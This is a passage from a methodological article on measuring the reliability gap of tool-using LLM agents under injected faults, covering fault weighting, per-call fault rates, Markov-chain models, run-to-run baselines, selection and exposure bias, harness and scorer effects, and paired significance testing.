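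Tests can use the same name for different faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* reports that a method that only retries failed calls succeeded in 73% of runs with stale data. In AgentCheck, the weakest agent scored 3 out of 10 on stale data with a retry rule and 4 without one. The main self-healing test sends a failure signal when data are stale, which triggers the retry, and draws a fresh random fault for each new attempt. AgentCheck returns stale data without an error, so the retry rule isn't triggered. In a separate self-healing test with plausible wrong outputs and no signal, methods without a checking step returned undetected errors in 13% to 18% of their outputs. Adding the check eliminated these errors for the kinds of wrong output tested.

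### Rewording and layout at equal severity

One kind of disturbance can look more harmful than another just because the tester applied it more heavily. Zhang and Guo (2026) controlled for this in *AgentDiff* when they compared changes in wording with changes in presentation. They changed the wording of arithmetic, mathematics and research questions by paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms, and the presentation by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. To match severity, they sorted the variants into ten bands by how much of the text had changed and took equal numbers of both types from each band.

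Rewording changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation changes did. The difference had the same direction in 64 of 68 combinations of model, question set and agent design, and three other measures of severity gave similar results. The size of the difference was less stable, falling to 11.1 points when the Qwen models were excluded.

Zhang and Guo count any change from the agent's original answer, including a change from wrong to right, so these percentages do not measure lost accuracy. They used a language model to judge whether each rewording kept the same correct answer, and a fixed rule to confirm that the presentation changes preserved every number and question word. If the language model accepted some rewordings that altered the question, part of the 19.7 points comes from agents that were right to change their answers.

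If a tester groups all changes to a request into one class, the result will depend on how many of those changes are rewordings.

### How the weights decide the result

If each stressed run contains one kind of fault, the overall gap is a weighted average:

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the gap for fault kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of stressed runs with that kind of fault. Suppose two systems lose the following numbers of percentage points.

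| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 2 | 6 |
| Missing tools | 24 | 9 |
| Silent corruption | 8 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Average with weights of 90%, 5% and 5% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

B has the smaller gap when the faults are weighted equally, but if 90% of faults are timeouts, A's gap is just over half of B's. System A is plausible, since Kraishan also found a small loss from timeouts and a large one from missing tools.

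The result here depends mostly on the share of missing tools, the only kind of fault that B handles better. Whatever the mix of the other two faults, B has the smaller gap if missing tools make up more than 21% of the total, and A does if they make up less than 6%. A tester who can't estimate the weights precisely may still be able to show that they lie on one side of such a boundary.

The same thing happens with real scores. AgentRobustBench has 22 kinds of disturbance in four classes: typos and rewording, duplicate or redundant tools, misleading tool names and descriptions, and runtime errors. Its overall score averages all 3,522 disturbed cases, so a class with more cases counts for more. The researchers built the test so that runtime errors supply a third of the cases and misleading names and descriptions a fifth. Qwen3-14B beats Qwen3-32B on this score by 52.9% to 52.4%, but Qwen3-32B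 leads by 53.6% to 52.4% when the four classes have equal weight.

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B nearly tie on both averages, but their scores differ widely by type of fault. Qwen3-14B scores higher under runtime errors (50% to 38%) and lower with misleading names (28% to 39%). Both models score about 75% without disturbances, so a buyer should choose between them according to which problem is more common.

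A weighted average of single-fault scores is a poor guide to performance when faults occur together. When Zhou and colleagues gave a small model a misleading tool, it scored 6.9%, and adding a typo to the request did not change the score, which was already too low to fall much further. Two faults could also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, for example if one disables the tool that the agent would use to recover from the other. Mazumder and Lia changed one response at a time and did not test combinations.

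### Where the weights come from

The best weights for predicting losses in a particular service come from its own incident logs and operational profile, a record of how often users make each type of request and under what conditions. If 90% of the incidents in a service's logs are timeouts, its operators have good reason to prefer A.

Logs have predictable errors, though. They underreport silent faults because nothing raises an alarm. If the logs behind the 90/5/5 weights recorded only one in five silent corruptions, the true shares would be about 75%, 4% and 21%, which would raise A's gap from 3.4 to 4.2 points. Logs may also count incidents when the weights should count affected runs. A two-hour outage is one incident, but it can disrupt thousands of bookings.

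Small logs also leave some uncertainty. If 5 of 100 recorded faults are missing tools, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the other two kinds of fault stay in the same proportion as before, A's gap could be from 2.7 to 4.7 points, still below B's.

Equal weights are a reasonable default for a new system with no history because they are easy to understand and a vendor can't adjust them to suit a product. Rabanser and colleagues weight resistance to tool faults, format changes and rewording equally by default, and suggest that users change the weights to fit their situation. But with equal weights, the gap still depends on how the tester divides the faults into kinds. If the tester splits timeouts into five subtypes and gives all seven resulting kinds the same weight, A's gap becomes 6.0 points and B's 6.9, so A now looks better even though neither system has changed.

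A worst-case analysis puts all the weight on the most harmful kind of fault, giving A a gap of 24 points and B a gap of 9. This suits a buyer who doesn't know the mix of faults or expects it to change suddenly, because no mix of these three kinds can push B's average gap above 9. But one very rare fault can decide the comparison, and adding kinds of fault to the test can raise the worst case but never lower it.

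Published tests rarely establish how heavily to weight each fault. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 disturbances to a bug report or a published study, which shows that the problem occurs but not how often. Chen and colleagues state that their faults are simulated, not taken from incidents. Testers can help most by publishing the gap for each kind of fault separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

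### Fault rates per tool call

Many tests set the probability of a fault for each tool call, not for each task. If every call has an independent probability $r$ of a fault, a task with $n$ calls meets at least one with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, a two-call task has a 36% chance of at least one fault and a five-call task has a 67% chance. Longer tasks, which are often already harder, are therefore stressed more. An agent that makes unnecessary calls is also exposed to more faults than an efficient one.

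The self-healing study tested per-call fault rates from 0% to 50% and compared five ways of organizing an agent on 100 tasks, with three random seeds. It used shared random seeds to build fault schedules intended to give every method the same faults at the same steps. A fixed workflow with no recovery succeeded in 70.1% of runs, full replanning in 93.8%, simple retries in 94.5% and the self-healing system in 98.8%.

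The methods may not have faced exactly the same faults, because the seed for each possible fault depends on the method as well as the task and step. The results also suggest a mismatch, since identical faults should have produced the same share of runs that succeeded without needing to recover from a fault. That share was 70.1% for the fixed workflow and 72.8% for full replanning. In a separate comparison of six versions of the self-healing system, it was 67.0% for all six. The mismatch between methods is too large to rank full replanning against simple retries, which differ by only 0.7 points. It doesn't undermine the 4.3-point lead of self-healing over retries, because those two methods had similar shares of runs that needed no recovery.

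That lead is 1.2 points across fault rates from 0% to 30%, but 10.6 points at rates of 40% and 50%.

The stated fault rate can also differ from the rate the agent experiences. Rabanser and colleagues use a default rate of 20% per call, but after built-in retries, only about 2% of calls still have a fault.

### From the test rate to the deployment rate

Testers use high fault rates because realistic ones produce too few faults to study. At 2% per call, only about four tasks in a set of 40 five-call tasks would include a fault. The tester then has to rescale a gap measured at a 20% fault rate to estimate the loss at 2%.

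A simple model does this with the probability $R$ that the agent recovers from a fault. A call causes no lasting harm if it has no fault, which has probability $1-r$, or if it has a fault and the agent recovers, which has probability $rR$. These add up to $1-r(1-R)$. All $n$ calls must go well, and the agent must also succeed at the task itself, so

$$p_S = p_N\,\bigl(1-r(1-R)\bigr)^n$$

Take an agent with 90% nominal success, 80% recovery and five calls per task. At a 20% fault rate, its stressed success is $0.9 \times 0.96^5$, or 73.4%, and its gap is 16.6 points. At 2%, its stressed success is $0.9 \times 0.996^5$, or 88.2%, and its gap is 1.8 points.

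The tester can also run the calculation in reverse to estimate the recovery rate from test results. If the 40-task example used five-call tasks and a 20% fault rate, the fall from 85% to 67.5% implies a recovery rate of about 77%. With that recovery rate, the 17.5-point gap would shrink to 1.9 points at a 2% fault rate.

Dividing the gap by ten gives nearly the same answer in these examples, but only because recovery is good. If the agent recovered from just 20% of faults, its gap would be 52.4 points at a 20% fault rate and 7.0 points at a 2% fault rate, while dividing by ten would give 5.2.

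Chen and colleagues measured success at four fault rates, so their results can be used to check the model. The table shows the success rates that the formula predicts for three of those fault rates, based on the measured result at 40%. The predictions assume ten calls per task, but assuming five or twenty would change them by less than a percentage point. The base agent is Qwen3-4B, which succeeds on about 64% of tasks when tools work. The improved agent is the same model with recovery training and notes on how to respond to each type of error.

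| Faults per call | Base agent, measured | Base agent, predicted | Improved agent, measured | Improved agent, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% | starting point | 43.8% | starting point |
| 20% | 35.3% | 37.8% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 53.2% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 61.0% |

The predictions are within about 3 points of the measurements. With 402 tasks, each measurement has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. The formula is much more accurate than proportional scaling, which would predict a gap of 5.3 points for the base agent at the 5% rate, where the measured gap was 11.1 points. But it underestimates the base agent's gap at low rates and overestimates the improved agent's, so it shouldn't be used to settle a close comparison.

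The benefit of the improvements also shrinks, from 22 points at the 40% fault rate to 9 points at 5%. A company deciding whether to pay for them needs to know the benefit at its own fault rate.

### When calls are not independent

The formula holds only if faults occur independently on each call, the chance of recovery stays the same throughout the run, and faults don't change the number of calls. Retries violate the last condition, because each one is another call that can fail.

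Outages break the first condition because they cause faults to occur together. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks when no calls fail, makes five calls per task and never recovers from a fault. If a fifth of all calls fail independently, 67% of runs have at least one fault and the gap is 60.5 points. If the same number of failures comes from outages that disable every call in a fifth of the runs, the gap is 18 points.

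Test software can also make faults depend on one another. Chen and colleagues allow at most five random faults per run and two in a row on the same tool. Lowering these limits to three and one raised the improved agent's success at the 40% fault rate from 43.8% to 52.2%, but raised the base agent's only from 21.6% to 23.9%. A report should state such limits because they are part of the fault distribution.

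Recovery can become harder after earlier errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of this difference may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. Either way, a model with one fixed recovery rate would overestimate success in runs with several faults.

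A Markov chain can represent some of this dependence. It describes a run as a series of states, such as planning, calling a tool, handling an error, success and failure, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Suppose that at every step an agent finishes correctly with probability 0.18, fails for its own reasons with probability 0.02, meets a fault with probability $f$, and otherwise continues. After a fault, it returns to work with probability $R$ and otherwise fails. Its chance of eventual success $u$ satisfies

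$$u = 0.18 + (0.80-f)\,u + fR\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{0.18}{0.20+f(1-R)}$$

Without faults, $u$ is 90%. With 80% recovery, it falls to 75% at a fault rate of 20% and to 88.2% at a rate of 2%, so the gaps are 15 and 1.8 points. These gaps are close to the earlier results, although run length now varies.

Adding states lets the chain represent damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses three: clean, contaminated and failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent repairs contamination with probability 0.5 per step, 77% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with only 44% if that probability is 0.1. Silent faults are therefore dangerous in long runs, because an agent rarely repairs an error it hasn't noticed. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses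 separate recovery rates for malformed calls that the software catches and wrong calls that run without raising an error.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how to fit a chain to records of real runs. The method sorts the recorded steps into states, counts the moves between them and converts the counts into probabilities. The chance of eventual success is then

$$e^{\top}(I-Q)^{-1}s$$

The matrix $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, $s$ contains the probability of going straight to success from each state, and $e$ marks the starting state. The matrix $(I-Q)^{-1}$ gives the expected number of visits to each state. To predict the gap at a different fault rate, the tester changes the probability of entering the error state and repeats the calculation. The paper recommends using these predictions to decide which changes are worth a new test, not to replace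 testing.

A prediction of this kind fails if the next state depends on more than the current one, for example if an agent's second error is harder to repair than its first. The paper simulated 15 data sets with this problem. Direct comparison with a model that uses the last two states detected the problem in all 15, but a check on the distribution of completion times detected it in none. On simulated records from seven agent designs, the fitted chains predicted the share of runs finished by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on raw benchmark records to future work.

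Undisturbed runs also contain too few errors to estimate recovery precisely. For one agent design in the paper, the estimated chance of going straight from a retry to success was 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Testers therefore still have to inject faults to predict performance under them.

### Whether gains carry over to other faults

The choice of faults would matter less if fixing one weakness also fixed the others. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on three of their four classes of disturbance, leaving out runtime errors, and compared it with a version of the same model trained on undisturbed examples. Without disturbances, both versions succeeded about 64% of the time.

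| Class of disturbance | Used in training | Gap after ordinary training | Gap after training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewording | Yes | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Duplicate or redundant tools | Yes | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Misleading names and descriptions | Yes | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Runtime errors | No | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The gap for runtime errors shrank by 27%, even though the model was not trained on them. Training directly on duplicate tools did not shrink the gap for those. The researchers think the model became more persistent. Its failures under runtime errors fell from 808 to 702, and the share in which it gave up without another call fell from 47% to 34%. It gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls.

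A second experiment measured how much training directly on a fault adds to training on other faults. Training on typos, rewording and duplicate tools raised accuracy with misleading names from 18.8% to 23.0%. When an equally large training set also included misleading names, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on the other faults helped, but less than adding the fault itself. The experiment used one small model on single-turn tasks, and the confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not chance differences between training runs.

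A fix for one fault helps least with another when the two need different remedies. In AgentCheck, the retry rule raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10, but its score on irrelevant answers fell from 3 to 2. Chen and colleagues found that giving the base agent recovery notes raised its success by 18 to 25 points under timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but its success fell by 4.6 points under factually wrong responses. An engineer who tests a fix only on timeouts could therefore report a large improvement and miss that the agent now handles wrong data worse.

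## Checking that the stress caused the loss

People who report a reliability gap usually mean that the faults made the agent do worse than it would have done in the same runs without them. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without a fault, so a tester compares a group of runs with faults to a group without them and attributes the difference to the stress. That inference fails if the groups differ in some other way, or if a difference of the same size would have appeared without any stress.

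### Differences between identical runs

*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that do web development, contains an accidental experiment on this question. Two of its set-ups differ only in what happens after a failed first attempt, and both ran with random sampling turned off, so their first-attempt results should match. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, and the model appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of them and gain the ability to solve 6 others. Most such changes come from the way servers process requests in batches. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between passes, but with one request at a time only 4 did. The size of the effect also depends on the test. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), reordering the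 requests changed about 6% of graded answers on one set of mathematics problems but under 0.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so testers can't rely on a noise figure from a different test.

Timeouts slow an agent down, so a stressed test may send its requests in a different pattern from the nominal one, which can also change how they are batched. Alternating between the two conditions, with the same number of runs in progress, should remove most of this difference.

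In a pass/fail gap, tasks that switch from pass to fail and tasks that switch from fail to pass largely cancel out, but not completely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. A 3-point gap between single runs could therefore arise without any stress.

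The most direct check is a run-to-run baseline. Suppose the tester in the 40-task example repeats the nominal runs, and 33 tasks pass the second time instead of 34, with 4 losses and 3 gains. Under stress there were 10 losses and 3 gains. Ordinary variation can account for the 3 gains and about 4 of the losses. The two nominal runs average 83.75%, which puts the gap at 16.25 points.

A single baseline comparison can mislead too. Xu and colleagues checked a rule that counts a problem as newly learned if the model failed it 128 times and then solved it at least twice in the next 128 attempts. The rule gave no false alarms in one comparison of the unchanged model with itself, but over 110 such comparisons it flagged 5.8% of the unsolved problems. The extra comparisons required no new runs, because every experiment in the study had started by testing the same untrained model. Similarly, a tester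 who studies five faults and runs a nominal set alongside each can compare the five nominal sets with one another.

If the stress is an edit to the request, an unchanged rerun may be the wrong baseline, because almost any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. They recommend comparing an edit with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the text, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. When they applied this method to an earlier study that reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

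The right baseline depends on the claim. A tester needs the placebo edit to show that one particular change matters more than others, but needs the unchanged request to show that rewording does any harm, because the placebo edit is then the stress under test.

### Four faults and a fault-free baseline

Kraishan designed a study around a run-to-run baseline. It tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as a file system and a travel-booking site. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. Each model attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. One pair then repeated everything with an extra instruction to check each tool result, for a total of 1,920 trials.

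Here, a model has recovered from a fault if it ends in the same state as in its own fault-free run. Failures on tasks the model can't do anyway are therefore not attributed to the fault.

| Condition | Trials where the fault occurred | Same final state as a fault-free run | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 99% | 59.6% | 91.6% |
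| Renamed parameter | 74% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 97% | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 39.9% | 91.2% |

Recovery is only 3 to 4 points below the 63.3% baseline with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value, so only the missing tool clearly lowers it.

Those three faults may still do some harm. The study has only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the baseline runs from 53% to 73%, so small losses could go undetected. The loss from a renamed parameter becomes statistically significant (p = .024) once the analysis accounts for the large differences between models. Two fault-free runs agreed in 84.4% of cases for the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 but in only 41.7% for three of the other models, so it is better to judge a single model against its own baseline.

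The last column of the table also needs a baseline. Agents treated the wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but they also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the tool call had worked. The wrong value therefore raised the rate by 32 points, so 58.8% overstates how often agents caught the error. The instruction to check each result made no detectable difference.

### Keeping only the tasks that passed

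Testers often want to leave out tasks that the agent never passes, because stress can't cause those failures. But if they run every task once in the nominal condition and stress only those that passed, they can create a false gap. Suppose the agent passes each task 70% of the time in both conditions, so the true gap is zero. The selected tasks will score 100% on the nominal run used to select them and 70% under stress, a gap of 30 points.

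If task $i$ passes with probability $p_i$ in either condition, the false gap is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p_i]}$$

The error is smaller when tasks differ more in difficulty. If half the tasks always pass and the other half pass 40% of the time, the average is still 70% but the false gap is 17 points. The false gap disappears only if each task either always passes or always fails.

Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Passing a task once is partly luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared accuracy on individual questions in two pairs of language models. Accuracy mostly fell on questions where it was high in the first measurement and mostly rose where it was low. Regression doesn't explain all of the changes, since the subjects that got worse differed between the model families. For the same reason that luck doesn't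 carry over, a tester who kept only tasks the system failed under nominal conditions would find that stress seems to help.

In the 40-task example, 34 tasks passed nominally and 24 of those also passed under stress. The gap on those 34 tasks is 29.4 points, compared with 17.5 on the full set. But only 30 of the 34 passed again in the repeated nominal runs, so selection accounts for 11.8 of the 29.4 points. The remaining 17.6 points are the estimated effect of stress on these tasks. A tester can therefore keep selection from inflating the gap by choosing tasks with one set of nominal runs and measuring the gap with fresh nominal and stressed runs.

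*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle false information from tools, and injected a fault only if the agent had first solved the task without one. This does not undermine the main results, which concern how often agents rely on the false information, but subtracting the success rate on the runs with faults from 100% would give an inflated gap. The rule also gives each agent its own set of tasks. For one kind of fault, the five agents qualified for between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases, so the paper repeated its analysis on the cases that every agent had solved.

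### Faults that never reach the agent

Exposure is the share of stressed runs in which a fault took effect. In Kraishan's study it was 71% for the missing tool and 74% for the renamed parameter, because these faults occur only if the agent calls the affected tool. A run that never calls it is in effect a nominal run with a stressed label, and such runs dilute the gap. If faults do nothing in runs that they never reach, then

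$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = e\,\Delta_{\text{exposed}}$$

Here $e$ is the exposure, $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the gap over all stressed runs, and $\Delta_{\text{exposed}}$ is the average loss in runs where a fault took effect. At 71% exposure, a fault that lowers performance by 23 points when it takes effect produces an overall gap of only about 16 points.

A fault can also fire without changing anything. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) includes a fault that cuts a tool's results short. It fired in 307 runs, but 84 of those had nothing to cut, for example because the result was a single row. Across all nine faults, 118 of the 2,100 runs assigned a fault never triggered it. The paper's results include all 2,100 runs, so they measure the effect of assigning a fault and probably understate what happens when a fault takes effect.

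Dropping the unexposed runs, as Kraishan did with 226 trials, can create a false gap because the agent's own behavior determines which runs remain. Suppose a fault has no effect on success. Seventy percent of the tasks are long, use the affected tool and pass 60% of the time, while the rest are short, don't use the tool and pass 95% of the time. The overall success rate is 70.5% in both conditions. If the tester drops the unexposed stressed runs, only the long tasks remain under stress, and comparing their 60% with the 70.5% for all the nominal runs gives a false gap of 10.5 points.

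The bias can also understate a loss. Kraishan chose the affected tool from the correct solution to each task, so an agent that never called it may already have gone wrong. Dropping those trials would remove failures from the missing-tool group, while the fault-free group kept all 384 of its trials. If so, the true loss from a missing tool is more than 23 points. Kraishan acknowledges that the agents' choices determined which of these trials stayed in the analysis.

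A better remedy comes from medical trials in which some patients never take the drug. The tester keeps every run, computes the overall gap and divides it by the exposure. If the fault took effect in 28 of the 40 stressed runs in the example, the exposure is 70% and the average loss per exposed run is 17.5/0.70, or 25 points. This calculation allows exposed runs to differ from the others in difficulty, but it assumes that the faults change nothing in runs they don't reach. It also magnifies the statistical uncertainty by the same factor as the gap.

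Dividing the loss by the exposure rate and dropping the unexposed runs sometimes give similar answers. Iannillo and colleagues found that 55 of 450 runs in their fault condition encountered no fault. The task-completion score fell by 60% with those runs included and by 67% with them excluded. Dividing the 60% loss by the 88% exposure rate gives 68%. The unexposed runs were still not a random sample. In 17 of them, the agent had called no tools but had given an answer that the judge found plausible.

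The tester can also record when the fault would have occurred in the nominal runs. Conditions are identical up to that point, so the nominal runs that reach it can be compared with the stressed runs that reach it. In the example with long and short tasks, both groups pass 60% of the time, and the false gap disappears. The method works only for the first fault in a run, because later behavior depends on what that fault did.

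Whatever the method, a report should include the result over all runs. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives results for all tasks separately from results for runs in which a planned tool crash occurred. With one model, the crash occurred in 197 of 200 runs for every set-up. With another, the number varied between set-ups, so a comparison of only the crashed runs would have covered different sets of tasks.

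Runs that never finish create a similar problem. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the pairings of task and agent configuration finished in some repeated runs but not others, so a ranking based on finished runs can depend on which ones finish. Iannillo and colleagues scored unfinished runs under faults as zero. When they counted only runs that finished in both conditions, the drop was 57% instead of 60%, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than crashes.

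### Effects of the harness and the scorer

A harness is the software around a model that passes its requests to the tools and handles the replies. If the harness deals with faults itself, the measured gap reflects the harness more than the model. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must download trade records page by page from an unreliable mock service and submit a clean table. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched the remaining pages and submitted the result. In five repeats of one task, the submitted files were byte-for-byte identical with all seven models tested, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5. When the models had to do this work themselves, their average scores ranged from 0 to 1.

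A gap measured with the standard harness describes the whole system, so it could still be useful to a company that runs the same harness, but it would not help in choosing a model.

Separately, ComtradeBench's original scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it, but not the data values. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty table with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

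This flaw affected a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed the hypothesis and analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to fit the results. They predicted that faults which escalate as an agent makes progress would do more harm than constant faults of the same average intensity. (Both conditions were stressed, so the difference between them is not a reliability gap.) Over 20 pairs of runs, escalation lowered GPT-5's score by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, with p = .034. Two other models showed no significant effect, but under the preregistered rule one positive result confirmed the prediction. When the researchers scored the same runs against the correct records, GPT-5's difference vanished, so preregistration had not protected the result from an invalid scorer.

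In a follow-up, every request used up part of a quota, and the escalating condition cut the quota partway through. Under escalation, the share of records retrieved now fell by 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points for three models. But a simple script that always retried and used no language model lost 9.6 points. Most of the models' loss may come from the smaller quota itself, not from bad decisions. Running a fixed script through both conditions is an easy way to check for this.

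Reading the transcripts can reveal that a failure has nothing to do with the intended stress. GPT-4o often scored zero on a ComtradeBench task designed to test how agents handle duplicate records. The model always began by requesting page 0, although the pages started at 1. In 14 of 30 runs, it eventually requested page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the request for page 0 and then submitted an empty table. Nominal runs without duplicates would probably have shown the same failures.

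The software that injects faults can itself disturb an agent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran every task without the injector, with an idle injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with faults. In 18 tests, they found no significant difference between runs with the idle injector and runs without an injector. Under faults, agents gave 27 plausible answers without evidence from their tools. They did the same in 21 runs with the idle injector and 16 with no injector, so most of this behavior would have occurred without any faults.

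Judgments by people or language models add another risk, because a judge who knows that a fault occurred may see effects it didn't have. Kraishan used a language model to decide whether agents had noticed a problem, and didn't tell it which trials had faults. Simple questions with known answers are safer still. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs by type of behavior, the models agreed on 67% of the runs. When the models instead compared each final answer with the correct one and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%.

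Even an accurate scorer can miss some of the harm. Kraishan's measure of recovery uses only the final state of the environment. If an agent reads a corrupted figure and repeats it to the user without writing it anywhere, the state is unchanged and the trial can count as recovered. This may partly explain why wrong values appeared to do so little harm.

### What the agent knew when it failed

A gap that survives these checks shows that stress caused failures, but not why the agent failed. In one fault that He and colleagues used, an airline's booking system confirms a change it has not made. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. A natural explanation is that agents trust their tools even when the evidence contradicts them.

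Most of the runs don't support that conclusion. In 57 of the 101, the agent never saw any contrary evidence. In another 27, it saw some only after it had first used the false information. So the agent could have ignored the evidence in at most the remaining 17.

The remedy depends on how the agent failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs and never saw the unchanged booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation only once. DeepSeek needs to check the booking routinely, while an agent that sees the contradiction and still relies on the confirmation needs to get better at using evidence.

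An experiment by He and colleagues supports this reading. When they removed a cue that encouraged agents to look at the booking again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. Because they changed the cue themselves, this is better evidence about causes than comparing agents that happened to look with agents that didn't.

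Agents sometimes rely on false information even when they can see evidence against it. Another fault moved a return flight to an earlier date, which contradicted the outbound flight shown in the same tool response. The agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs that He and colleagues could assess.

Comparisons based on an agent's behavior after a fault are easy to misread. Among runs with persistent faults, Kaynar and colleagues found fabricated answers in 20.7% of those with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, compared with 7.0% of those with three or more. This difference does not show that retrying prevents fabrication, because the low-retry group includes the runs with incomplete data, which have no visible error to retry and lead to the most fabrication. When access was refused, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

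Their controlled comparison is more convincing because they changed only the content of the faulty response and kept the tasks and the injection point the same. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the response contained incomplete data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

In Kraishan's data, a similar problem hides a possible benefit of noticing the fault. Within each kind of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, although the association weakened after accounting for the model. The pooled recovery rates were nearly identical, at 55.6% when agents noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't, because agents were least likely to notice wrong values, which rarely affected the final state.

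Recovery can also mean different things. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived after the agent had relied on the false booking confirmation, the agent no longer endorsed the confirmation at the end. A scorer that reads only the last message would count these runs as successes, even if the customer had already acted on the mistake.

### A design for the 40-task test

The tester in the running example could separate most of these explanations with four sets of runs.

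| Set | Fault injector | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | None |
| B1 | Idle | None |
| B2 | Idle | None |
| C | Active | As planned |

The difference between A and the average of B1 and B2 estimates the injector's effect. The difference between B1 and B2 is the baseline for run-to-run variation. Subtracting C from the average of B1 and B2 gives the reliability gap. Running each task three times in each set would take 480 runs. The tester should alternate between the sets, so that a change in the provider's servers affects all of them, and should keep the harness, time limits and number of simultaneous runs the same. The tester can then use a paired test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

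The tester can use set A to identify and leave out tasks that the agent never solves, because the gap is calculated only from the other sets. The estimate of the injector's effect should still use all 40 tasks, since choosing tasks by their results on A would inflate A's score relative to B1 and B2.

In B1, B2 and C, the software should log when the first fault occurs or would have occurred. The tester can then report the exposure, the gap over all runs, and the gap among runs that reached that point. Runs that crash or hit a limit stay in the analysis as failures, and the report should state how many there were in each set.

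Before starting, the tester should feed the scorer correct, empty and invented submissions to see whether it can tell them apart. Running a simple script with a fixed retry rule, with and without the faults, shows how much of the loss doesn't depend on the model's decisions. To claim that the agent ignored evidence, the tester has to find the step where the evidence appeared and the step where the agent first relied on the false information.

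The tester should keep the full transcripts and final states, because a scoring error may be found only later. Zhang and colleagues could correct their preregistered result by rescoring the original runs, without repeating the experiment.

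## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

In the 40-task example, the agent failed 10 tasks under stress that it had passed under nominal conditions, and passed 3 that it had failed. A significance test estimates how often run-to-run variation alone would produce a split at least that uneven.

### Why pairing by task helps

The tester could forget which task is which and compare 34 passes out of 40 with 27 out of 40, as if the two conditions had used different tasks. The standard error of the gap would then be 9.4 points. But a task that is hard in the nominal condition is usually hard under stress too, and subtracting the scores task by task removes this shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the saving:

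$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_N, x_S)}{n}$$

Here $x_N$ and $x_S$ are a task's expected scores in the two conditions, Cov is their covariance, and $n$ is the number of tasks. In the example, pairing lowers the standard error to 8.7 points, about as much as adding seven tasks would. The benefit is small here because the nominal and stressed results are only weakly correlated (0.16), but it is often larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between language models and found that an unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

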